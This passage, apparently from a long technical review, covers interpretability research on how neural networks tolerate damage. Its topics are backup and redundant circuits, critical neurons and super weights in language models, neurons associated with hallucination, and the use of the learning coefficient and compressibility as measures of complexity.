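| Relation between A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
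| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A chain that needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interchangeable copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B replaces 70% of A when A is missing | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| B cancels 70% of A | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

Copies, backups and counterweights all produce a joint loss greater than the sum of the separate losses, so an excess does not establish that a backup exists. Removing B alone helps to distinguish counterweights from the other two, because the score improves if B is a counterweight.

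A joint loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and for triples the ratio was 0.59. The paper infers that each feature carries enough information by itself. But if one feature were enough, removing another alone should have done little harm. Features that act in a chain also give a ratio below 1, so these figures are poor evidence for hidden backups, even if they show some overlap.

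An all-or-nothing score can make many small contributors look like backups. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flipped some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of them alone would not have flipped the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Removing single heads still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so each head was contributing.

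Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a small enough group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 subsets of six neurons that help a language model handle "an" before a vowel, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers silenced. Losing any one of the six barely mattered, leaving the model's predictions 0.06 to 0.07 from the intact ones on a scale where 0 means identical. Another small group, which copies earlier text, did contain a neuron that was necessary to the group's effect. Losing that neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

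Testing every combination becomes impossible for larger groups. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined. A network with a million neurons has half a trillion pairs, and testing a thousand of them per second would take about 16 years. Random masks remove many neurons at once, but at 1% damage a mask removes both members of a given pair only about once in 10,000 trials.

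The search takes much less computation if the main parts are already known. Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head once with the name movers in place and once without them, then ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew. This took 284 evaluations for 141 heads. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method finds the backups for a particular part, so a researcher has to identify that part first.

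Researchers can also use the weights to choose which parts to remove together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well each head's outputs line up with what later heads read, and sorted the heads into communities. Removing one community from GPT-2-small destroyed 94.7% of its ability to copy a sequence from earlier in the text. In GPT-2-large, removing the five induction heads, which specialise in such copying, lowered the copying score by only 3.6%, while removing the whole community lowered it by 102%, to slightly below zero. Removing a large group can also impair the model generally, so this test needs a comparison with random groups of the same size.

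### Pairs and triplets in a worm's nervous system

The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is small enough for an exhaustive search. Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used a wiring diagram of 279 neurons and 95 muscles to calculate how many muscles the worm could control independently in response to a gentle touch. The calculation used only the connections and did not simulate the neurons' activity. The result was 89 muscles for an intact worm, and removing any one of 20 neurons lowered that number.

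They then removed every possible pair (38,781) and triplet (3,580,779). In 58 pairs and 1,427 triplets, the loss exceeded what the effects of smaller removals predicted. The clearest cases are 57 pairs and 46 triplets in which removing any smaller part of the set had no effect. The other 1,381 triplets are less convincing because most of them probably combine one of the 20 individually important neurons with one of the 57 pairs. There are 1,140 such combinations, and addition alone predicts a loss of two muscles for each, but a table in the preprint by Towlson and Barabási puts only 44 triplets in that category.

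One pair, VA09 and VA10, shows how a network can tolerate damage without duplicate neurons. Two muscles receive input from only four neurons, which probably carry three independent signals. Losing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, enough for two muscles. Losing both probably leaves one. The worm tolerates the loss of either neuron because it has one spare signal, so the two neurons need not do the same job.

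Such pairs made up 0.17% of all pairs of individually dispensable neurons, so a random sample of 300 of those pairs would more likely than not contain none. The study predicted them from wiring alone, and its method can detect only whether the worm loses control of a muscle, not whether its control gets weaker. However, experiments on live worms had already found the same kind of dependence. Worms could still move backwards after the removal of either of two types of neuron, AVA or AVD, but not after the removal of both.

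### More features than neurons

Copies spread one function over several neurons. Networks can also pack several functions into the same neurons, which is called superposition. It lets a network represent more features of its input than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across the neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if the features seldom occur together.

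*Superposition and Dropout*, a small study of toy networks, explored how dropout in training changes this arrangement. Each network had to compress a set of artificial features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. With five rarely occurring features and two neurons, a network trained without dropout represented the features as five evenly spaced directions. Suppose one of these directions lies along the first neuron. Silencing that neuron erases the feature and leaves the other four represented only by the second neuron, two as positive values and two as negative ones. The network can then no longer tell apart features with the same sign, so losing one neuron harms all five features.

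When trained with dropout, the network never stored more than two features in a neuron, one as positive activity and one as negative. Silencing a neuron would then destroy at most two features. Dropout also reduced superposition in larger toy networks, though it made them somewhat less accurate. But when features were common and differed in importance, dropout encouraged a little overlap.

The study's tentative explanation is that a feature spread over n neurons escapes dropout entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so spreading it over more neurons makes it more likely to be disturbed. The same formula applies to necessary neurons, but a disturbed feature is not always lost. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, 1% damage affects it in 63% of masks, but most of those masks hit only one or two of its neurons.

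Superposition therefore complicates counting the neurons behind a behaviour. Two behaviours that use the same number of features may involve very different numbers of neurons, and one neuron may count towards dozens of behaviours. An experimenter can at least test several behaviours under the same masks and record which fail together.

### Dropout in pretraining

Because dropout affects both copies and overlap, two models with different training may tolerate damage differently even if their behaviours are equally complex. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained models of 110 million to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout. The models without dropout did better on every measure, including predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using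 it. Dropout mainly keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely, and a model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to fit them that closely.

Liu and colleagues also edited facts in the trained models. One editing method worked slightly better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with and without it. They suggest that dropout leaves a model with several independent copies of each fact, which makes the fact harder to change. They did not look for the copies, however, and the first method succeeded more than 99% of the time on both kinds of model. Morcos and colleagues provide stronger evidence that dropout produces copies, because their digit networks could memorise shuffled labels and still withstand damage up to roughly their dropout rate. Pretraining without dropout may reduce this source of redundancy, but the model in the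 Hydra study had no dropout and still recovered most of what it lost when McGrath and colleagues ablated its middle layers.

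## Searching for the few neurons that matter

Random masks are unlikely to reveal a small critical set of neurons, especially if the neurons can substitute for one another. Suppose a network fails only when it loses three particular neurons together. If damage silences each neuron independently with probability p, a mask silences all three with probability p³, which is one in a million at 1% damage. At 50% damage the chance is 12.5%, but losing half of the other neurons would probably ruin the network anyway, so the experimenter would have no reason to suspect those three.

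| Neurons that must all be lost | 1% damage | 10% damage | 50% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 0.8% |

A large network has too many combinations of neurons to test them all, so a targeted search starts with a ranking. The researcher gives every neuron a score that takes little computation and might predict its importance, then silences the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on until the behaviour breaks. The researcher then silences random sets of the same size, with the same number of neurons from each layer. Without that comparison, a collapse might only mean that those layers are fragile, as AlexNet's first layer is.

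A search can prove that a small critical set of neurons exists by finding one, but failing to find one proves little, because the ranking may have placed the important neurons too low.

### Critical neurons in 21 language models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ran a search of this kind on 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They made 100 noisy copies of a 30-token passage by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model. They then ranked neurons by how far their activations moved, on average, from their noiseless values. Finally, they set activations to zero in order of rank, adding one neuron at a time, until the model's perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its starting value.

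Every model reached that point after losing between 3 and 45 neurons. The table gives the effect on other text, from Wikipedia, for six of the models.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.76 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
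| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The paper's abstract links a rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model, but the results report that rise for Gemma-7B. A model that guessed evenly among all the tokens it knows, about 128,000 for Llama 3, would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A higher perplexity means that the model is confidently wrong, and beyond that level the exact size of the rise matters little. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose much less than Gemma-7B's, but it still scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried. Llama-3.3-70B also scored zero on all seven, and it answered simple questions with strings of backslashes.

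Qin and colleagues count any output of any component in any layer as a neuron, and they put the total for the 72-billion-weight model at over 1.1 billion. That works out to about 65 weights per neuron. Neurons in such models have thousands each, so the total may include the same output many times, perhaps once for each token. The collapse does not depend on how neurons are counted, but a rate of three in a billion probably exaggerates how rare these neurons are. Most of them are outputs of the down projection, the last step of an MLP block, which adds the block's result to the model's running total. Researchers who count only the activations in the middle of each block would not call these outputs neurons.

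Silencing random sets of neurons did far less harm. In 100 trials on each of three small models, silencing 1,000 random outputs of an earlier step in the MLP blocks raised average perplexity from 18.2 to 20.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 13.5 to 24.7 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 17.9 to 113 in Llama-3.2-1B. The standard deviation in Llama-3.2-1B was 191, larger than the average, so a minority of the random sets probably caused most of the increase. Silencing 1,000 random attention outputs raised perplexity to between 14 and 28. In three models of about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose only gradually as the random sets grew to 1,000 neurons.

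The figures for the small models, though, come from components other than the down projections, which contain most of the critical neurons. Randomly chosen outputs of the same down projections would be a closer control. It would be surprising if this control reversed a contrast as large as four neurons against a thousand, but it could show that down projections are fragile in general.

### Backups within the critical set

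For two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues also silenced every possible subset of the four.

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

An experimenter who silenced one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the four mattered. The effect was similar but more gradual in a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model with three critical neurons. Asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after losing the first neuron, 0.46 after losing two and 0.000005 after losing all three.

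Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. If so, losing one should have disabled the rest, but both small models kept working as long as any one of their four critical neurons was intact. Their figures fit better with neurons that back each other up, because joint ablation of interchangeable copies produces this pattern.

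The size of a set found this way is also only an upper limit on how many neurons are critical. The search adds neurons in order of rank and never removes any, so a set may include neurons that contribute nothing. The size also depends on the quality of the ranking. For Llama-3.3-70B, passages shorter than ten tokens gave sets of 10 to 39 neurons, while longer ones consistently gave seven. The 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B might therefore contain a much smaller critical set. Testing this would take 45 runs, restoring the neurons one at a time and leaving each one restored only if the model stays broken.

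### Super weights

A single weight can be critical too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one weight could raise a language model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to guessing. In a model with 1.28 billion weights, overwriting a random 0.01% would change 128,000 weights and still miss the critical one 99.99% of the time.

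Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed caused a collapse in all five models they tried. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%. Choosing the most likely of four supplied answers evidently requires much less of a model than producing text, so whether a weight looks critical can depend on the score used.

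Subramanian and colleagues then chose weights in five other models by size alone, and zeroing those weights had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. This is weak evidence, because two of the five models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and Qin and colleagues found critical sets of 11 and 4 neurons in versions of those models. A large weight does little if the activation it multiplies is small. The published super weights had been identified by the extreme activations they produce, which are probably a better guide than size.

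Rankings by activation have a mixed record. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* isolated a very small set of "keystone neurons" by looking for strong activation across many kinds of task, and removing them made the models collapse. Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their activations, without requiring strong activation across many tasks, and found that silencing the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration at a larger scale. It studied models that send each token through a few of many blocks, called experts, and found that a very small number of these experts were pivotal.

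It is less clear what these critical parts do. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time. Earlier researchers had found that such extreme activations stay about the same whatever the input. A neuron with a nearly constant activation resembles the earlier example of a neuron whose activation is always 5, which only acts as an extra bias.

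A side experiment by Qin and colleagues also suggests that Llama-3.3-70B depends on large values from its seven critical neurons more than on any particular information in them. Zeroing these neurons raised perplexity from 5.54 to 3.85 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. If the neurons carried information about the current text, reversing their signs should do more harm than zeroing them. Replacing each activation with its usual value at that position would test this interpretation directly. If the model still worked, the neurons would be necessary as fixed settings rather than for the information they carry.

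### Shared neurons in Pythia-160M

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) chose neurons that behaved similarly in two models, without trying to predict their importance. They ran Pythia-160M and GPT-2 on the same text and looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, whose activations rose and fell together. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. This gave 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 MLP neurons (about 7%), which they call Rosetta neurons.

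Setting the Rosetta neurons to zero sharply worsened the model's predictions. The damage was greater than with five random sets of 2,672 other neurons, each with as many neurons from each layer as the Rosetta set. These controls are closer than those Qin and colleagues used, because they rule out the possibility that the chosen neurons merely sit in fragile layers. They don't rule out the possibility that Rosetta neurons are more active than others, so that zeroing them makes a larger change. Kousar and Zia's shuffled-change control would test that.

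Random damage can't miss all of the important neurons when there are thousands of them. A random 7% mask silences about 194 of the 2,672 on average. But the resulting damage curve averages over important and unimportant neurons, so it doesn't show that a particular 7% matters far more than the rest.

Dravid and colleagues also found that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the network, roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with 100 times as many neurons would have only about 16 times as many Rosetta neurons. If Rosetta neurons remain as important in large models, performance would depend on a shrinking share of the network, but Dravid and colleagues ablated them only in the small model.

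### Neurons that every behaviour needs

A neuron whose loss breaks everything a network does is not where any one behaviour is stored. Without its seven critical neurons, Llama-3.3-70B can't do arithmetic or name the capital of France. This doesn't show that it does arithmetic with those neurons, just as a computer's failure to add numbers when unplugged doesn't show that the power cable does the adding.

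Scoring other abilities under the same mask tests whether the silenced neurons serve one behaviour in particular. If they do, silencing them should ruin that behaviour and leave the others roughly intact. The comparison abilities need to be about as fragile as the one under study, because general damage tends to show first on difficult tasks. A model that fails at advanced maths but still completes simple sentences may just have slight general damage. The most convincing result is a pair of masks, one that ruins one ability and spares another, and a second that does the reverse.

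Some of the earlier experiments included this control, such as Eichin and colleagues' removal of memorised passages and the test of five attention heads used in school maths. Perplexity on ordinary text, which Dravid and colleagues used, can't show this specificity because it depends on nearly everything a language model does.

### Necessary and sufficient

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour works with that set alone. Neither property implies the other. An experimenter can test whether a set is sufficient by silencing every neuron outside it.

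| What the behaviour needs | Is A necessary? | Is A sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Yes | No |
| Either A or B | No | Yes |

Researchers leave much of the network running when they test whether a few neurons are sufficient for a behaviour, and the result depends on how much they leave. The test of the six neurons for "an" before a vowel, for example, left the other layers intact. With the rest of the network running, the two small Llama models needed at least one of the four critical neurons to keep working, but any one was enough, so no particular one was necessary. This does not show that the four neurons could produce language without the rest of the network.

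Subramanian and colleagues tested a related idea, that training only the most important weights should be enough to teach a model a task. They trained the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions and kept the others fixed. Accuracy fell from 61% to 26%. Training 4,096 random weights in the down projections instead, with the super weights excluded, raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. The experiment differs from a sufficiency test because the fixed weights still took part in every computation, and most of the 4,096 largest weights were probably not critical individually. But it shows that adjusting weights with a large influence on the whole model can be a poor way to improve one skill. A change that helps with the training questions may disrupt other computations that use the same weights.

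### Neurons associated with false answers

Several recent studies have traced narrower behaviours to small sets of neurons. The usual first step is to find neurons whose activity tracks the behaviour, which is easier than showing that the behaviour depends on them. Dravid and colleagues found one neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose activity distinguished JavaScript in a collection of code in six programming languages, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Testing whether the model needs this neuron to write JavaScript requires ablation.

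Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer. They had six models answer trivia questions repeatedly, labelled the answers as true or false, and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output during the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights in the classifier to zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons kept a nonzero weight. On trivia questions, classifiers using only these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons.

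Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons influence behaviour by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text and abandon a correct answer when the user objected. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user, and that making up an answer is one example of it. The name "hallucination neurons" would have seemed accurate if they had tested only factual questions.

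The neurons look less special in a later test by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search with stricter labels, counting a question only if all ten of a model's answers were right or all ten were wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, silencing the nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only one percentage point. They report a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the model without the selected neurons with the intact model, not with one in which random neurons were silenced.

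The direction of the effect is also puzzling, since one might expect silencing neurons that predict false answers to make a model more accurate. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counts a refusal to answer as wrong, so a model that declined to answer more often would lose points.

Cavus and colleagues also found that the search could easily have selected other neurons. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep only one, and small differences in the data determine which. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the search had left out. Repeating the search on resampled trivia data gave sets that overlapped about as much as two sets of ten neurons that share six. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

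Silencing the selected neurons may have done so little because these near-duplicates were still active. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing control neurons from the correlated ones, but silencing each selected neuron together with its near-duplicates would test the explanation more directly. They did not check whether the model kept its other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could account for the drop in accuracy.

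## What tolerance of damage says about complexity

StefanHex and Julian_R hoped to judge a goal's complexity by how much damage it tolerates. They reasoned that a simpler goal places fewer conditions on the weights and so has a larger solution volume, which should make it harder to break.

Inferring simplicity from a damage test reverses this argument, first inferring volume from tolerance and then simplicity from volume. Both steps can be made mathematically precise, but both are less reliable than they seem.

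### Counting free directions

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considered a network with N weights that has to produce one correct number for each of k training examples, where N is larger than k. Each example normally removes one direction in which the weights can vary, so the weights that give the same outputs on all k examples usually form a set of dimension N − k.

The set of equally good solutions can have more dimensions if the examples place overlapping conditions on the weights. To measure the overlap, Hebbar takes the gradient of the output for each of the k examples, which lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. These gradients are the columns of a matrix G, whose rank is the number of linearly independent columns. For a network with N weights, the set has at most N − rank(G) dimensions.

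Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The gradients for this model are the inputs. They are independent, so the rank is 2, and the solutions form a line along w₃. If the second input is instead (2, 0, 0), with a label twice the first input's label, its gradient is twice the first gradient, so the rank is 1 and the solutions form a plane.

In a deeper network, the gradients for different inputs can overlap when the network discards information. If a layer gives identical activations for two inputs, every later layer does too, and the gradients for the two inputs agree for all the later weights. Hebbar proposed that discarding information in this way is the main immediate cause of flat regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. At a perfect solution under squared error, rank(G) is also the number of directions in which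 the loss curves upwards.

Spencer Becker-Kahn objected in the comments that the bound follows from a standard theorem about smooth functions. The derivation as written doesn't depend on the function being a neural network, so it would be surprising if it revealed anything substantial about deep learning. Becker-Kahn also thought that "information loss" was nearly another name for low rank, and so explained little. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork for his claim about how networks lose information, but he later stopped believing that the precise form of that claim was relevant to practical networks.

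The bound is also only an upper limit. Suppose a network has one weight, t, and outputs t² when the right answer is 0. At t = 0 the gradient is 0, so the rank is 0 and the bound allows a whole line of solutions, but t = 0 is the only one. The squared error, t⁴, is very flat near zero but not constant. If there are more examples than weights, as there usually are for large language models, N − k is negative and the simple count is uninformative.

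Hebbar's own experiments gave little support to the idea that simple circuits occupy flat regions and that training therefore finds them. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, neither the dimension of the solution set nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. When he gave the networks more spare weights, training found the unusually flat solutions less often. He guessed that less flat solutions had become more available. Many small regions can together take up more space than a few large ones, and the count of free directions does not account for this.

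### The learning coefficient

The loss t⁴ is flat at its minimum but rises on either side, so describing it requires a measure of how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts such a measure from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function.

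Take a trained network at a minimum of the loss, and draw a small ball around it in the space of weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c depends on details such as how steep the walls are, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by 16 multiplies the volume by 16^λ.

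With one weight, the volume is the width of the tolerated range. A loss of t² stays below ε when t is within √ε of zero, so λ = 1/2. A loss of t⁴ stays below ε when t is within the fourth root of ε of zero, so λ = 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Range of t if the loss is t² | Range of t if the loss is t⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.1 | ±0.32 |
| 0.0001 | ±0.01 | ±0.1 |
| 0.00000001 | ±0.0001 | ±0.01 |

The range is ten times wider for t⁴ than for t² at a tolerance of 0.0001, and a hundred times wider at 0.00000001. So when λ is smaller, more of the nearby weights remain acceptable as the tolerance shrinks.

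If the loss is a sum of squares of r weights and does not depend on the others, λ is r/2, so 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss. A network's loss usually does not have this form, and λ can be well below half the number of weights.

The multiplicity matters when solution sets cross. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, v and w, and should always output 0. For an input of 1 the loss is (vw)², which is zero if either weight is zero, so the solutions form a cross. With both weights between −1 and 1 and a loss of at most 0.0001 allowed, about 5.6% of the square is acceptable. If the loss were w², only 1% would be acceptable. Both cases have λ = 1/2, but the cross has m = 2, and the resulting logarithmic factor accounts for its extra area.

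Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. It is therefore unaffected by rescaling ReLU layers, which changes a network's response to noise but not the function it computes. Measuring the volume only within a small ball also keeps it finite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes λ as a measure of a network's effective local complexity.

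### Estimating the coefficient from perturbed weights

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move. A program starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. At each step it moves the weights towards lower loss, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.01, the estimate of λ is about 11.

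This is close to a damage test, but it differs from adding plain random noise. For example, one network might have loss 100a², which depends strongly on a single weight, and another might have loss b₁² + b₂² + … + b₁₀₀², which depends weakly on each of a hundred weights. Adding noise of size s to every weight raises the loss by 100s² on average in both networks. They would therefore appear equally robust in a plain noise test, although λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 50 for the second.

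The program that estimates λ can tell them apart because it keeps moving towards lower loss. It moves far along directions where the loss rises slowly and only a little way along steep ones, so each direction in which the loss grows as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ, however steep it is. A test with random noise of a fixed size measures the total steepness of the directions rather than their number. The 2022 argument was about the number of conditions on the weights, so λ is closer to it than a noise test is.

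Lau and colleagues checked their estimates of λ on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known, and found them accurate. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR10. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) all gave a lower estimate of λ and better accuracy on new pictures, even though the training loss usually fell to about zero regardless of the settings. That fits Morcos and colleagues' prediction that memorising networks use more of their capacity. But the experiment varied the training settings rather than the behaviour, so it can't show that a more complex behaviour would raise λ.

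### Description length

A network that tolerates large changes to its weights doesn't need to store them precisely. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used noise to estimate that NETtalk needed about four bits per weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for this connection between tolerance and storage.

A sender wants to transmit n pieces of data to a receiver who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. The sender first transmits a description of a trained network, to limited precision, and then the data in a code based on that network's predictions. Greater precision makes the description of the network longer and the coded data shorter. The best compromise is a tolerance, meaning the increase in loss allowed from imprecise weights, that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At that tolerance the acceptable weights fill a share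 of the space that falls roughly as 1/n^λ, so specifying a region that small takes a description of length about λ log n.

The total code length exceeds that of the ideal code by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows. Each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to the description of the network. In an ordinary statistical model, where every weight matters independently, each weight adds half a bit per doubling. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their source exactly, and neither assumption strictly holds for language.

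The formula also helps explain whether training favours simple solutions, because the total message length depends on both accuracy and λ. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples, the more accurate solution shortens the data part of the message by 100 units but takes about 830 more units to describe. With a million examples, it shortens the data part by 10,000 units and takes about 1,240 more to describe. Its total message becomes the shorter of the two above about 104,000 examples.

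This resembles the tree-chopping agent, which began with a simple behaviour and later replaced it with a more complex one that earned more reward. But the theory behind the switch is about Bayesian learning, which evaluates all possible settings of the weights against the data. Urdshals and colleagues describe the evidence for such switches in ordinary training as purely empirical.

### Compressing the Pythia models

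If λ measures how precisely a network's weights must be set, networks with a larger λ should fail sooner as their weights are rounded more coarsely. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument for how much sooner. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h places the network in a cell of volume about h^d. If the cell can be no larger than the acceptable volume, ε^λ for a tolerance of ε, each weight needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits. With two weights and a tolerance of 1/256, each weight needs four bits when λ = 1 and one bit when λ = 1/4.

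The argument is based on volume and leaves out shape. A compact cell may not fit inside a long, thin region of larger volume, which is one reason to test the prediction.

They tested it on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each copy, they limited the weights to a range from −m to m, where m is a cut-off, not the multiplicity. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels within that range and chose the cut-off that did the least harm. They then found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. They also tried other kinds of damage and compared the tolerance with their estimates of λ during training.

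| Damage | What happened as the estimated λ rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | The models needed more levels, close to a straight line |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | The models mostly became harder to compress, but the largest levelled off |
| Noise proportional to each weight | The models mostly tolerated less noise |
| Noise of equal size in every weight | The pattern was less clear |
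| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | The curves were too rugged to compare |

For rounding, the fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 means that every point lies on the line. Urdshals and colleagues fitted only the points from selected stretches of training. The fits were worse when they set the cut-off at the largest weight instead of optimising it.

A more serious difficulty is that λ and the required number of levels both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. The curves looked similar when plotted against the training step instead of λ. The results agree with the theory, but something else about longer training, such as the changing sizes of the weights, could also make models harder to round. A better test would compare models with the same amount of training and different values of λ. The theory also holds in the limit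 of tiny increases in loss, whereas a tolerance of 0.5 lets perplexity rise by about 65%. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

The two kinds of noise probably behaved differently because the weights change in size during training, and only proportional noise adjusts for this. Proportional noise also gave the pattern that Urdshals and colleagues expected. On this evidence, it is the better choice for a noise test of complexity.

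Head removal is the closest of these experiments to the ablation tests earlier in the report, and it gave the least usable result. Urdshals and colleagues chose heads at random, set their weight matrices to zero and trained the rest for another 1,000 steps, with the removed heads held at zero. They did not compare how much removal the network tolerated with λ because several of the curves were so uneven. Heads differ greatly in importance, so a curve could easily jump when a random selection includes an important one. Averaging over many selections might smooth the curves, but retraining after each one would take much more computation.

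Urdshals and colleagues also doubt their estimates of λ, which were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. If 2λ were an effective number of weights, a language model with billions of weights would be as simple as an ordinary statistical model with several hundred, a result they call unrealistic. The theory behind the estimating program doesn't cover all neural networks, and the results depend on a setting that controls how strongly the program favours low loss. The only value the theory recommends for it was too small to give stable estimates. They therefore kept the settings fixed for each model and compared it only with itself at other stages of training.

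### Volume at a fixed tolerance

A direct attempt to measure volume makes the estimates look even less certain. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that random starting weights would already behave like a particular trained network. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they put it at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

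Scherlis and Belrose's program picks a direction from the trained weights and moves along it until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by a set amount. It then estimates the volume from the distances in many directions. In so many dimensions, a few unusually long directions can account for nearly all of the volume, so sampling directions at random almost always gives an estimate that is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often, using records that a common training program already keeps. They also weight the space by the distribution of the starting weights, which keeps the total finite.

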